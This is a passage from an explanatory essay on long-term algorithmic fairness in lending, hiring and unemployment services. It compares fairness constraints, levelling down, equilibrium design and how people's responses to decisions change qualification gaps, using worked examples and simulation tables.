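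They then simulated an algorithmic policy. They computed three versions of the risk score, one without a fairness constraint, one pushed towards demographic parity and one pushed towards equal opportunity. They ranked people by each score and assigned places in that order. In the table below, people at highest risk come first, as in Flanders, and each person gets whichever programme with room left has the best estimated effect. The figures are rates of long-term unemployment in per cent. Small mismatches in the gaps are due to rounding.

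| Places | Risk score | Women | Men | Gap | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | none | 43.6 | 39.7 | 3.9 | 41.4 |
| Existing number | unconstrained | 40.4 | 37.2 | 3.2 | 38.6 |
| Existing number | demographic parity | 40.8 | 36.8 | 3.9 | 38.6 |
| Existing number | equal opportunity | 40.9 | 36.8 | 4.1 | 38.6 |
| Five times as many | unconstrained | 35.1 | 34.2 | 0.9 | 34.6 |
| Five times as many | demographic parity | 36.0 | 33.3 | 2.6 | 34.5 |
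| Five times as many | equal opportunity | 36.2 | 33.2 | 3.0 | 34.5 |

With the existing number of places, the unconstrained score narrows the gender gap and the equal-opportunity score slightly widens it. With five times as many places, the unconstrained score nearly closes the gap, while the equal-opportunity score leaves three-quarters of it.

The reason is that women were at higher risk. At a 50% cut-off, the share classed as high-risk by the unconstrained score was 12 percentage points higher for women than for men, and the score was about equally well calibrated for both. The constraints bring women's scores closer to men's and so understate women's risk. Suppose a constraint takes three points off every woman's score and adds two to every man's. A woman with a true risk of 45% then scores 42 and ranks below a man with a true risk of 41%, who scores 43. Many such swaps leave men and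 women with roughly equal numbers of places in the effective programmes, so both improve by similar amounts and the old gap remains.

Zezulka and Genin also conclude that the constraints undermine efforts to lower long-term unemployment overall, but their figures don't support this. With the existing number of places, the overall rate is 38.6% under all three scores. With five times as many, it is 0.1 percentage points lower under the constrained scores. Women make up 44% of the test set, so with the existing places the equal-opportunity score leaves about 70 more women and about 70 fewer men out of work than the unconstrained score does. The constraint shifts unemployment from men to women without adding to it, so the case against it depends on caring about the gap between them.

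A man could object to the unconstrained score. Among people who did become long-term unemployed, the share classed as high-risk was 17 percentage points higher for women than for men, so a man heading for a year without work was less likely to be identified. Equal opportunity is meant to prevent this. But a supporter of the single risk limit would still prefer the unconstrained score, because it estimates everyone's risk as accurately as it can and ranks everyone on one scale. The procedural view and the concern for outcomes agree here because the places go to the people with the worst prospects. In lending, loans go to the people with the best prospects, so an accurate score favours the group that is already ahead.

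The Austrian order of priority was no more efficient. With existing places and the unconstrained score, it also left 38.6% long-term unemployed, with a gender gap of 3.4 points. Putting the people at highest risk first also narrowed the much larger gap between Swiss citizens and foreigners from 15.8 points to 9.5, though nobody had targeted that gap.

These results come from a simulation on data from 2003. It assumes that the policy doesn't change people's characteristics, and it predicts the effect of offering five times as many places using data from courses that few people attended. If graduates of the computer courses took jobs that other applicants would have got, expanding the courses would help much less. The simulation also uses the same estimates to pick each person's best programme and to predict the result, so errors in those estimates can make the policy look better than it would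 be. When Zezulka and Genin assigned people to programmes at random instead, the unconstrained score still did better than the equal-opportunity one, but the difference was small (3.6 points against 4.0). They tried two fairness constraints and enforced neither exactly.

### Who decides what counts as qualified

Judging by outcomes avoids the problem that institutions define qualification themselves, which would remain even if qualification were easy to measure. Someone who would repay a loan at 5% interest may default at 20%, so the interest a lender charges helps determine how many members of a group are "qualified". If the black employees in *Griggs* had obtained the required high-school diploma at the same rate as the white employees, the qualification gap would have closed, but they would have spent years on study that the job didn't need.

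Fish and Stark (2022) make a broader version of this criticism in *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair*. Decision-makers determine who deserves equal treatment when they choose which data define a good outcome, which characteristics count as sensitive, and who can skip the algorithm. A target of equal qualification leaves those choices with the bank or the employer and puts the burden of adapting on the disadvantaged group.

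Defenders of equal qualification can answer that qualifications last. Equalising incomes through transfers works only while the government keeps funding them, whereas people with a useful skill can earn an income from it without further help. This is a good argument for equalising skills that many employers value, but it gives only weak support to equalising how well people meet a single firm's requirements.

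Someone also has to choose how to measure outcomes. If the measure is how many people are out of work for 12 months, someone who takes a miserable job counts as a success. Zezulka and Genin call their own approach "rather paternalistic" because it ignores what the unemployed would prefer. Moving from qualifications to social goods therefore doesn't settle who should choose the measure, but it does make the choice easier to challenge, since a jobseeker knows whether she has found a job she wants, while a loan applicant has to rely on the bank to tell her whether she fits its definition of a good borrower.

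### Making groups equal by making one worse

If equality is good in itself, then a change that harms the better off and helps nobody is an improvement in one respect. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1991) based the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism on this implication. The qualification gap is open to this objection. If group A falls from 60% qualified to group B's 30%, the gap disappears and nobody in group B is better off. Raab and Liu's softened version of feedback control narrows the gap in this way in its first round. Other models have equilibria that are equal but worse for both groups. The objection applies equally to gaps in social goods, since a government could close the gender gap in unemployment by keeping more men out of work.

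Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that researchers in the field unintentionally level down. Their software minimises a gap between groups while preserving as much accuracy as possible, which often involves making the classifier worse for the group it serves better. In cancer screening, a hospital could equalise detection rates by missing more cancers in men, without finding any more in women. Mittelstadt et al. call this "strict egalitarianism by default", because few of the researchers involved chose the philosophy that would justify it.

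Most egalitarians are pluralists, who value welfare as well as equality, so they can reply to Parfit that levelling down is worse on balance. Parfit (2012) thought this missed the point, because a theory can be wrong about what makes an outcome better in one respect even if its overall conclusion is right. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin rejects the objection's premise that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for somebody. He argues that most people think it bad if the wicked prosper more than the good, even where changing this would benefit no one.

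Parfit's own alternative was the Priority View, that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Someone who holds this view sees nothing good in group A's decline. They still have a strong reason to help group B, but the reason is that its members are badly off, not that others are better off. To them, the gap is useful mainly as a sign of where help is needed.

The force of the levelling-down objection depends largely on whether one group's losses make room for others. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down where a good is scarce and one group holds an entrenched advantage, as when a college can't afford to fund women's sport at the level its men's teams have enjoyed. In Paaßen and colleagues' model the number of places is fixed, so the protected group can get more only if the larger group gets fewer. That is redistribution, and the objection doesn't apply to it. A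 lender that can make as many good loans as it finds can't justify levelling down in this way, because one borrower's ability to repay doesn't reduce another's.

Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equal rates with minimum rates. A regulator would require a screening tool to detect at least, say, 85% of cancers in each sex, rather than the same share in both. Detecting fewer cancers in men would not help a tool meet that standard. Raab and Liu's goal lacks a minimum, but the same idea would supply one, for instance that at least half of each group should be qualified. However, a minimum allows any inequality above it. Groups that are 90% and 50% qualified would meet it indefinitely, which a supporter of equal qualification would regard as abandoning the goal.

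### Equal shares without equal standing

In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), one of the cases that Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss, the US Supreme Court let the city of Jackson, Mississippi, respond to a desegregation order by closing its public swimming pools. Black and white residents were then equal in having no access to public pools. Part of what was wrong with this, beyond the white residents' loss, was the message to black residents that their neighbours would rather not swim than swim with them.

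Relational egalitarians think that equality is mainly about how people relate to one another. In Elizabeth Anderson's 1999 version, the aim of justice is to end oppression and let people "stand in relations of equality to others". Fish and Stark argue that nearly all computational definitions of fairness concern how an institution distributes things, and they built a small model of hiring to show what such definitions miss.

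If a firm hires a candidate at a wage w, the candidate ends up with w − 1 and the firm with 2 − w, so a wage of 1.5 splits the gain equally and a wage below 1 leaves the candidate in need. Suppose both believe that no other firm would pay this candidate more than 0.5. The firm offers 0.5 and the candidate accepts, ending up with −0.5. Other firms might have paid 1.5, but neither side finds out, because the candidate never turns the offer down. If both had believed that other firms would pay 1.5, the same candidate would have got 1.5. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which people need to be right only about what actually happens.

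Fish and Stark call an equilibrium blatantly unfair if it leaves one side at zero or below when another equilibrium would leave both sides above zero. A firm that offers every candidate 0.5 is blatantly unfair, yet it satisfies demographic parity, equalised odds and the usual rules about treating similar individuals alike, because it treats all candidates equally badly.

The example also counts against treating equal qualification as an end in itself. If two groups are equally able but firms believe only one of them has other offers, they pay that group's members 1.5 and the other group's members 0.5. The qualification gap is zero, so by Raab and Liu's definition there is nothing left to correct.

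Someone who judges policies by social goods has a partial answer, because wages are a social good. A study of pay would show the difference between the two groups, and a minimum wage above 1 would rule out the worst outcome even when the firm treats everyone alike. Fish and Stark's own test uses payoffs, and they acknowledge that it detects unequal distributions as well as unequal relations. They also accept that equal standing depends partly on material equality. But under a minimum wage, the candidate would still have to take whatever the firm offers. Anderson is also concerned with dignity and having a say at work, which a payoff of w − 1 can't represent.

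Under Fish and Stark's test, an offer of 0.5 can be blatantly unfair even if the firm is right that nobody else would pay more. They accept this awkward result and suggest that the remedy may be to change the market rather than the offer. Responsibility then lies largely with someone other than the institution making the decision, as it does when a fair college admits unequal numbers from two groups.

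### Helping the worst off first

Following the Priority View seems to reduce the total benefit from help, because the worst off are often not the people who gain most from it. Wu, Abebe and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics*, show that this loss can disappear over many rounds. They compare a "Rawlsian" policy, which always helps the people with the lowest welfare, with a "utilitarian" one, which helps those for whom help makes the most immediate difference. They cite Austria's employment service as an example of a move from the first approach towards the second.

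In their model, welfare rises for people who get help and falls for those who don't. Better-off people gain more from help and lose less without it. For example, suppose a government can help one of four people each round. A person gains between 7 units (if poor) and 9 (if well off) with help, and loses between 2 (if poor) and 1 (if well off) without it. Help therefore makes a difference of 9 to a poor person and 10 to a well-off one, so the utilitarian policy soon settles on helping the same person every round. That person gains 9 a round while the other three lose 2 each, an average gain of 0.75. The Rawlsian policy helps all four in turn. Each becomes better off, until they gain 9 in a round with help and lose only 1 in a round without it. The average gain is then 1.5.

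This works because the budget is large enough. Even someone at the bottom gains 7 units from one round of help, which covers the 6 lost in the other three. Wu and colleagues call this the survival condition and prove that, if it holds and people's gains and losses have the same limits, the Rawlsian policy does at least as well in the long run. If no policy can keep everyone from sinking, the result reverses. Suppose even the well off lost at least 4 units in each round without help. If four people took turns, they would all sink, whereas giving all the help to one would keep that person rising. Helping the worst off first would then come close to levelling down.

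The advantage of helping the worst off also depends on the poor losing more than the rich when they get no help. In simulations where everyone lost the same amount, the two policies tied, and where the well off lost more, the utilitarian policy did better. Under the same conditions, choosing people at random gives the same long-run average as helping the worst off, only more slowly. The utilitarian policy falls behind because it permanently leaves most people without help.

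Wu and colleagues started their model with incomes from a US Census Bureau survey, which they condensed into 206 simulated people. As with the credit-score data, only the starting point was real. Each policy helped one person at a time, and the utilitarian policy did better for the first few hundred rounds but worse after that. Wu and colleagues suggest that governments could use pilot studies to learn how fast people gain with help and decline without it. But a short pilot that only compared the two policies' results would make the utilitarian one look better, even where it does worse in the long run.

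## The case for requiring both at once

Raab and Liu's theorems apply only to particular present-period fairness conditions under one response rule. Some researchers therefore treat the conflict as a design problem. An institution can choose among many policies, and one of them may satisfy a fairness condition on today's decisions while also moving the groups towards equal qualification.

A small example shows that this is possible. Suppose again that 60% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, and that a bank can recognise who is. In each round, 10% of the qualified people in group A and 20% of those in group B become unqualified, whatever the bank does. Unqualified people in either group have a 30% chance of becoming qualified if they get a loan and a 10% chance if they don't. The bank lends to every qualified applicant, so it satisfies equal opportunity in every round. It also lends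 to a quarter of the unqualified people in group A and all of those in group B. Group A stays at 60%, while group B rises to 45%, then 52.5%, and comes within one percentage point of group A after five rounds.

This works because equal opportunity lets the bank decide how many unqualified people to accept from each group. Under equalised odds, the bank would have to accept the same share of unqualified people from both groups, and the gap would settle at 15 to 17 points whatever share it chose. The solution is also expensive and has to be permanent, because group B goes on lapsing faster. Even when 60% of group B is qualified, the bank has to keep lending to the other 40%. If a repaid loan earns one unit and a default costs six, the bank loses 180 units per 100 members of group B in every round.

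### Separating past from present discrimination

*Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Hu and Zhang, 2022) separates the two requirements with a causal graph, a diagram in which each arrow stands for a direct cause. In its lending example, an arrow from an applicant's group to the applicant's initial finances represents past discrimination. Group and finances both influence the bank's decision, which influences the applicant's finances in the next round.

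To measure short-term unfairness, they change only the group that the bank sees. If an applicant with the same finances would have a 70% chance of a loan as a member of group A and a 60% chance as a member of group B, the unfairness is 10 points. To measure long-term unfairness, they keep the group that the bank sees fixed and change the group that shaped the applicant's initial finances. The effect passes through every later decision, and they record how much it changes the chance of acceptance in the last round. Their short-term condition is close to the procedural demand for like treatment, while the long-term condition requires that an old disadvantage no longer affect decisions.

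The bank then looks for the policy with the lowest value of

λᵤ × prediction error + λₗ × long-term unfairness + λₛ × short-term unfairness,

where the three weights add up to one. The search is circular, because the policy changes the population on which the bank has to judge it. Hu and Zhang train a policy, simulate the population that it would produce, retrain the policy on that population, and repeat until it stops changing. They prove that the process settles if people's features respond weakly enough to changes in the policy, but acknowledge that this criterion may be hard to meet in practice.

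They tested the method on 5,000 simulated applicants over five rounds. The table shows the last round, with unfairness in percentage points.

| Policy | Accuracy | Short-term unfairness | Long-term unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness condition | 91.7% | 17.4 | 34.0 |
| Demographic parity | 72.5% | 23.2 | 48.1 |
| Equal opportunity | 81.4% | 2.0 | 35.2 |
| Hu and Zhang's method | 69.2% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

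Demographic parity did worse on both measures than no condition, probably because a classifier has to take account of group membership to equalise acceptance rates. Hu and Zhang's method nearly eliminated both kinds of unfairness but made the most mistakes. In a second test, starting from 3,000 people's records in a Taiwanese credit-card dataset, both kinds were below one point after four rounds with the method. Its accuracy was 69%, compared with 82% for the unconstrained policy.

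"Long-term fairness" here describes the bank's decisions in the last round, so these results don't show that the groups became equally qualified. A lottery would score zero on both measures, since it ignores group and finances. In the simulation, applicants' finances also improve by a fixed amount each round, 1.0 in one group and 0.2 in the other, regardless of the lending policy.

The two conditions can also conflict, a problem the method was supposed to avoid. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (Lear and Zhang, 2025) describes a 2024 study by the same research group, which found that an institution may be unable to remove the effect of group membership on people's later qualifications if its decisions cannot depend directly on group. A bank, for example, may have to treat the groups differently to undo a difference between them.

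### Choosing the equilibrium first

Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, work backwards from the state in which they want the population to settle. They divide credit scores into bands and calculate how likely a member of each group is to move from one band to another. For a move from band x to band k, they add up, over every combination of decision and outcome,

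chance of the decision at x × chance of the outcome at x × chance of then moving to k.

The bank controls only the first factor. It needs to know the second, how likely people with a given score are to repay, and the third, the response rule. It then searches for a policy under which the distribution of scores settles in a state that meets its target. The target might be the highest profit possible while qualified people's chances of a loan differ by at most one percentage point between groups. It can also be equal qualification.

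The search considers only policies under which people can get from any band to any other, given enough time, and don't move through the bands in a fixed cycle. Each group then settles into a single distribution across the bands, wherever it started, by a standard theorem about Markov chains (processes in which the next state depends only on the present one). The bank never has to change its policy, so people with the same score in the same group have the same chance of a loan in every round.

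The opening example is a Markov chain with two bands. If a fraction a of a group's unqualified people become qualified in each round and a fraction b of its qualified people become unqualified, the qualified share of the group settles at a/(a + b). If the bank lends to everyone, a is 30% and b is 20% in group B, so the group's qualified share settles at 60%.

By the same reasoning, a one-time subsidy that raises everybody's score does not change where the population settles. Changing the equilibrium requires changing people's chances of moving between score bands, for example by lending to different people or making credit cheaper so that more borrowers can repay.

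The guarantee depends on these chances staying fixed while the policy is fixed. In Raab and Liu's model they change, because a person is more likely to become qualified when more of their group is already qualified. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the isolated communities where the conflict was worst.

Rateike and colleagues tested the approach on the FICO data, assuming that repaying a loan tends to raise a borrower's score and that defaulting leaves it unchanged. Their policy reached the fair state from various starting distributions and earned the bank only slightly less than a profit-maximising policy would. A policy that they retrained in every round to satisfy equal opportunity did so by lending to everybody. However, their assumption about defaults is more generous than that of Liu and colleagues.

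A second test used records of 5,278 criminal defendants from COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, and covered the case where the institution doesn't know the chances of moving. The target was again a difference of at most one point. The table shows the results over 200 rounds, and its last column divides the published totals by 200.

| What the institution learns from | Gain per round at equilibrium | Gap at equilibrium (points) | Average gap per round (points) |
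|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to learn: true chances known | 0.049 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Old records only | 0.049 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Its own decisions, from scratch | 0.043 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Old records, then its own decisions | 0.049 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Using only old records, the institution missed the target by a factor of seven, but its own gain barely fell. It could therefore fail to notice the mistake if it watched only its profits.

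Decisions may be unfair before a fair equilibrium is reached. The policy doesn't prevent this, so Rateike and colleagues suggest that a government or the bank itself pay subsidies during the transition. They simulated a sudden shift in scores in the third round, like one a subsidy might produce. In one population, decisions were fair from the seventh round on. In another, the shift made decisions less fair and the transition longer. A subsidy therefore has to go to the right people, but if it does, nobody has to accept an unfair decision for the sake of a later generation.

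Yin and colleagues' algorithms learn by trial and error, so they need no estimate of the response. According to Lear and Zhang, Yin and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the institution's cumulative losses and fairness violations stay within certain limits. A limit on total violations still allows some rounds to be very unfair to the people judged in them. A total violation of 5 over 200 rounds could mean a gap of 2.5 percentage points in every round, or a gap of 50 points in ten rounds and none in the rest.

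### An equal chance to improve

Another approach replaces the present-period condition with one that takes the future into account. Equal improvability, for example, compares refused people's chances of being accepted after limited effort. *Equal Improvability* (2022), which introduced the condition, counts only effort that affects the true outcome, such as earning a higher salary, and excludes changing one's marital status because a classifier favours married applicants.

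This condition is related to demographic parity by a simple equation. In any group,

share refused but within reach = share refused × share of the refused who are within reach.

Bounded-effort fairness makes the left-hand side equal across groups. Demographic parity equalizes the first factor on the right, and equal improvability equalizes the second. A classifier that satisfies two of the three conditions therefore satisfies the third, provided that some refused people are within reach. If 60% of one group and 30% of the other are qualified, a bank that accepts exactly the qualified people fails demographic parity, so it can satisfy at most one of the two conditions about effort.

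Enforcing equal improvability reduced accuracy only slightly in a test on census records of 195,665 Californians. The classifier predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and refused people could try to reach acceptance by gaining up to three levels of education. Without the condition, the classifier was wrong about 18.4% of people, and the chance of reaching acceptance for refused men or refused women differed from the overall chance by up to 3.1 percentage points. Three ways of enforcing the condition reduced this difference to between 0.5 and 0.8 points and raised the error rate to between 19.3% and 20%.

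In simulations over several rounds, the two groups' scores also converged faster under equal improvability than under demographic parity, other conditions about effort, or no condition. Much of this is due to the response rule, under which only refused people improve, and they try harder the closer they are to the cut-off. Putting the cut-off within reach of both groups therefore helps. If only acceptance raises scores, as Paaßen and colleagues assume, there is no reason to expect the same result.

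The rule also produces extreme gains just below the cut-off. A person at distance d below it gains 1/(d + 0.25)² units in a round, which is 0.64 units at a distance of one unit but nearly 16 units just below the cut-off. By comparison, the standard deviation of scores within a group is initially between 0.5 and 2 units. Equal improvability also did better in further simulations that used a different response, where most of the other conditions made the groups less equal. Those results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on this formula.

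### Equal gains in place of equal levels

Lear and Zhang propose a condition they call qualification gain parity. An institution satisfies this condition if members of both groups can expect the same total improvement in their qualifications while it makes decisions about them.

Requiring equal gains doesn't close a gap between groups. If group A is 60% qualified and group B is 30% qualified, and both gain ten points, they end up at 70% and 40%, still 30 points apart. Both could also lose ten points, falling to 50% and 20%, and still satisfy the condition. To close the gap, group B has to gain 30 points more than group A, which violates the condition.

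How one measures gains also matters. Lear and Zhang define gains for individuals. If one applied the idea to whole groups and measured progress by the logarithm of the odds, Raab and Liu's single cut-off would give both groups equal gains forever without closing the gap between them.

Lear and Zhang deal with this in an extension that counts the starting gap as part of the gain. They imagine an earlier round in which both groups had the same distribution of qualifications. With groups of equal size, both would have been 45% qualified, so group A has already gained 15 points and group B has lost 15. Total gains are equal only if group B gains 30 points more than group A from now on, so the condition amounts to equal qualification in the end.

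The original version deals more with present decisions. Lear and Zhang split the difference in gains into three parts: what would happen if the institution refused everyone, the direct effect of acceptance, and the delayed effect of moving people into positions from which they improve faster or more slowly. The direct effect is closely connected to benefit fairness, a present-period condition that Drago Plecko and Elias Bareinboim proposed. It requires people who would benefit equally from acceptance to have the same chance of being accepted, whatever their group.

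The two conditions can conflict unless both groups contain the same mix of people who would benefit. In the opening example, a loan makes an unqualified person 20 points more likely to become qualified and doesn't affect anyone else's qualification. Suppose the bank lends to a quarter of the unqualified people in each group, which is fair in terms of benefit. Group A, with 40 such people in every 100, gains 2 points directly from the loans, and group B, with 70, gains 3.5. By the standard of equal gains, the bank has favoured group B, even though the difference helps to close the gap in qualification.

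In lending simulations with repayment rates from two real loan datasets, Lear and Zhang's method reduced the difference in gains more than three earlier methods did. When the starting gap was included, it also brought the groups' qualifications closer. Training reduced the direct effect more than the delayed effect, so the method worked mainly through the decisions themselves. Adding benefit fairness usually lowered the bank's profit.

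### Conditions that stop conflicting

Equal qualification would end the clash between demographic parity and equalised odds. It would also end the conflict between equalised odds and sufficiency, which requires that people who get the same decision be equally likely to be qualified in every group. A classifier that accepts 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in each group satisfies equalised odds. But if 60% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, 86% of the people it accepts from A are qualified and only 63% of those from B. If 60% of each group is qualified, the figure is 86% for both.

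Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and co-authors, proved that an imperfect classifier can't generally satisfy two of these three conditions unless the groups are equally qualified. An institution has some control over who is qualified if people respond to its decisions. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* that researchers usually dismiss the exception for equally qualified groups because they assume the institution has no such control.

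Somerstep and colleagues' main example is an employer whose workers can improve their skills at a cost, which may be higher in one group. As older workers retire and new ones decide how much to train, the workforce gradually adapts to the hiring policy. They show that an employer with enough freedom in how it corrects old inequities can bring both groups to the same distribution of outcomes and satisfy the conditions together. They aim to do this without discriminating against the advantaged group.

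Their result applies to the final state, and they write that they are not concerned with the steps before it. Someone who thinks every decision must be fair could accept the whole argument and still object to how the employer reaches that state.

### When fairness also pays the institution

Two papers from 2026 study how fairness affects an institution's losses once its decisions have changed the population. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* considers a lender that gives fairness a weight between zero and one and gives the remaining weight to its own losses. On old data, raising the fairness weight improves the disadvantaged group's result and worsens the lender's, or leaves them unchanged. The paper examines when a higher weight would leave neither side worse off and at least one better off in the next round, with each policy applied to the population it has created.

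This can happen because applicants just below the break-even point cost the lender very little. Take the lender that gains one unit from a repaid loan and loses six from a default, so that it breaks even at an 86% chance of repayment. An applicant with an 84% chance costs it 0.12 units on average. Suppose her chance rises to 89% if she repays, so that a second loan to her earns 0.23 units on average. She has an 84% chance of repaying the first loan, so accepting her now is worth 0.19 units in the next round. If she defaults, the lender refuses her next time and loses nothing more. The paper compares only the results of the second round, but in this example the second-round gain would also cover the first-round cost.

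Whether the argument works depends on the type of fairness. If fairness means helping the group that does worse, the lender never has to refuse more people from the other group, so some positive weight on fairness is better for the lender than none whenever repayment raises scores. If fairness means equal rates, the lender may turn away good borrowers from the advantaged group, and it benefits only if it gains more from the disadvantaged group than it loses on the advantaged one.

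In simulations with the FICO data, a default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned. With fairness of the first type, the lowest weights were worse for both sides than some higher weight. This was true of every weight below 0.09 if repayment raised a score by 37.5 points, below 0.19 if the rise was 75 points, and below 0.27 if it was 150. At these limits, the cut-off for black applicants fell from about 655 to 620, 580 and 550 respectively, while the cut-off for white applicants stayed the same. Under the equal-rates version, with a 75-point rise, the lender did best by ignoring fairness. A weight of about 0.4 raised the cut-off for white applicants, who made up 88% of the total, from about 600 to 700, and this levelling down harmed the lender as well as the people it refused.

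An institution can also gain by making people less qualified. Suppose a lender judges itself by accuracy and counts refusing a good borrower as a mistake. If it refuses someone with a 50% chance of repaying, it is wrong half the time. If it lends to her instead and she defaults, the damage to her credit may lower her chance of repaying to 10%. The lender will then look more accurate, because refusing her next time will be wrong only one time in ten.

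The paper confirms this with a simulation in which defaults lower scores and nothing raises them. Putting more weight on fairness made black applicants less qualified and the lender more accurate. When the lender counted only profits and losses on the loans it made, the apparent gain disappeared. Fairness measures can mislead in the same way. If being refused lowers people's qualifications more than a default would, equal opportunity can appear to improve because fewer of the refused people are still qualified.

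Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, compare the price of fairness over one round with the price over many. This price is the largest share of its best possible gain that an institution can lose by meeting a fairness condition, which requires the groups' mean scores after the decisions to differ by no more than a fixed amount.

Over one round, the condition can eliminate nearly all of the lender's profit, even when the groups are almost identical. Suppose one in a hundred members of group A is a profitable borrower and nobody else could benefit from a loan. If the groups' mean scores are already as far apart as the condition allows, the lender has to refuse those borrowers because lending to them would widen the gap, and it loses its whole profit.

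For lending over many rounds, Jabbari and Wang recommend what they call an investment policy. The lender accepts everyone whose score a loan is expected to raise, even if this loses money at first. If a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default removes 150, the lender accepts anyone with at least a two-thirds chance of repaying. A lender that loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan would normally require 86%. Scores rise over time, more borrowers become profitable, and the gap between the groups shrinks as people in both reach the top of the scale. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, this policy narrowed the gap and earned more than a policy that maximised each round's gain and two policies that restricted the gap directly.

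This may be the most attractive way to meet both requirements, because both groups face the same cut-off. A supporter of the single risk limit could accept it. But it relies on a score meaning the same thing in both groups, which isn't the case in the FICO data. It also relies on loans improving people individually. Under Raab and Liu's imitation rule, no common cut-off, however low, can close the gap.

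The theorems behind the policy need stronger assumptions than the simulation does. In one version, the chance of failure among people who would benefit from loans must be smaller than 1/N, where N is a large constant. If N is 10, they all have a more than 90% chance of repaying, so a lender with six-to-one costs already makes money on all of them and the investment costs it nothing. In another version, a loan raises every person's expected score, so with enough loans everybody ends up at the top. Jabbari and Wang acknowledge that the lender has to be able to absorb its early losses, and they leave a rule requiring fairness in every round to future work.

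### Whether an institution can learn the response safely

The main objection to all these methods is that they require knowledge of how people respond, or a harmless way to get it. Hu and Zhang gave their algorithm the true response rule so that errors in the causal graph wouldn't affect the test, and they note that a graph learned from data could introduce such errors. As with feedback control, a mistake about how people respond could widen the gap.

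Rateike and colleagues answer that an institution can estimate the response from old records before exposing anyone to a new policy. The records could even come from another bank, as long as borrowers there respond in the same way. The institution could then examine the whole path to equilibrium. If it found that no policy leads to the target, it could change the target or look for other measures. Rateike and colleagues concede that the response may change over time, and they treat it as fixed only for a limited period.

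But such records are rare. Most datasets in the field contain no follow-up, so Rateike and colleagues had to simulate the history their method learned from. Real records would also have selective labels, since a bank sees repayment only from people who got loans.

Learning from new decisions doesn't require a complete history, but it takes a long time. Rateike and colleagues point out that reoffending data usually cover two years, students take three to six years to graduate, and loans can run for 30. Their best result without known chances needed ten rounds of updating, which would take 20 years if each round had to wait for two-year reoffending data. Each update can also treat people unequally, because two applicants with the same record can get different decisions if one applies before the update and the other after.

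Exploration also means deciding some cases in order to learn from them. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* gives the example of a court that grants bail on a coin flip, and recommends that future methods learn from historical data instead. Yin and colleagues' limits on total violations restrict how much unfairness the learning can cause overall, but they don't protect individual defendants.

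A stricter guarantee may be impractical. Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, required a learning algorithm never to favor one action over another with a higher long-term reward. Their condition compares actions, not groups, but it shows how hard it is to be fair while still learning. The best policy satisfies the condition automatically, but if an algorithm must satisfy it throughout learning, the time it needs to produce good results grows exponentially with the number of possible states. The time grows far more slowly if the algorithm only has to satisfy the condition approximately. An institution that doesn't know the response rule may therefore have to accept some unfair decisions while it learns, even if the policy it eventually finds is fair in every round.

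## When equal acceptance narrows the qualification gap and when it widens it

Supporters and opponents of demographic parity disagree first about how acceptance affects people. In Paaßen and colleagues' model, acceptance raises people's scores, and parity closes the qualification gap. In Coate and Loury's model and in Raab and Liu's, easy acceptance weakens the incentive to qualify, and parity can entrench or widen the gap. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) presents a single model that can use either assumption.

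The institution in their model sees a feature such as a credit score but can't see who is qualified. It gives each group the cut-off that earns the most in the current round, subject to a fairness condition if there is one. Each person is then qualified in the next round with probability T, which depends on whether the person is qualified now and whether the institution accepted them.

| | Refused | Accepted |
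|---|---|---|
| Unqualified now | T00 | T01 |
| Qualified now | T10 | T11 |

T01 is the chance that an unqualified person who gets a loan becomes qualified, and T10 is the chance that a qualified person who is turned down stays qualified. Both probabilities reflect a person's willingness to make an effort, how much that effort requires and how much support the community gives. They stay constant over time but can differ between groups.

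Zhang and colleagues describe two opposing effects of acceptance. It may give people resources or encouragement (the "leg-up" effect), and it may make them complacent ("lack of motivation"). The leg-up effect dominates if accepted people are more likely to be qualified next time than refused people who started with the same qualification status (T01 above T00 and T11 above T10). Lack of motivation dominates if both inequalities are reversed.

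### One round under each response

Suppose again that 60% of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, and that a bank can recognise who is qualified. Without parity, it lends to exactly those people. To reach parity, it can either also lend to 30 of every 70 unqualified people in group B or turn away half of the qualified people in group A. The table shows each group's qualification rate after one round and the gap in percentage points.

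| | Leg-up dominates | Lack of motivation dominates |
|---|---|---|
| T11, T10, T01, T00 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 |
| No parity | 62% and 41%, gap 21 | 50% and 35%, gap 15 |
| Parity by extra loans in B | 62% and 50%, gap 12 | 50% and 32%, gap 18 |
| Parity by refusals in A | 56% and 41%, gap 15 | 56% and 35%, gap 21 |

In the leg-up column, each of the 30 extra loans raises an unqualified person's chance of becoming qualified from 20% to 50%, which adds 9 points to group B's qualification rate. In the other column, each loan lowers that chance from 20% to 10%, which subtracts 3 points. The refusals in group A don't change group B's rate. They narrow the gap in the first column by lowering group A's rate and widen it in the second by raising group A's rate.

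The calculation reduces to three factors. In each round the old gap is multiplied by

- T11 − T00 without parity,
- T11 − T01 if the bank makes extra loans in group B,
- T10 − T00 if the bank refuses people in group A.

With the numbers in the table, extra loans therefore speed up convergence if T01 is higher than T00, which depends on how loans affect unqualified people. Refusals speed it up if T10 is lower than T11, which depends on how refusal affects qualified people. The two methods can have opposite effects. If a loan helps unqualified people but makes qualified people careless, parity narrows the gap faster when the bank reaches it by adding loans in group B, and more slowly when the bank reaches it by refusing people in group A.

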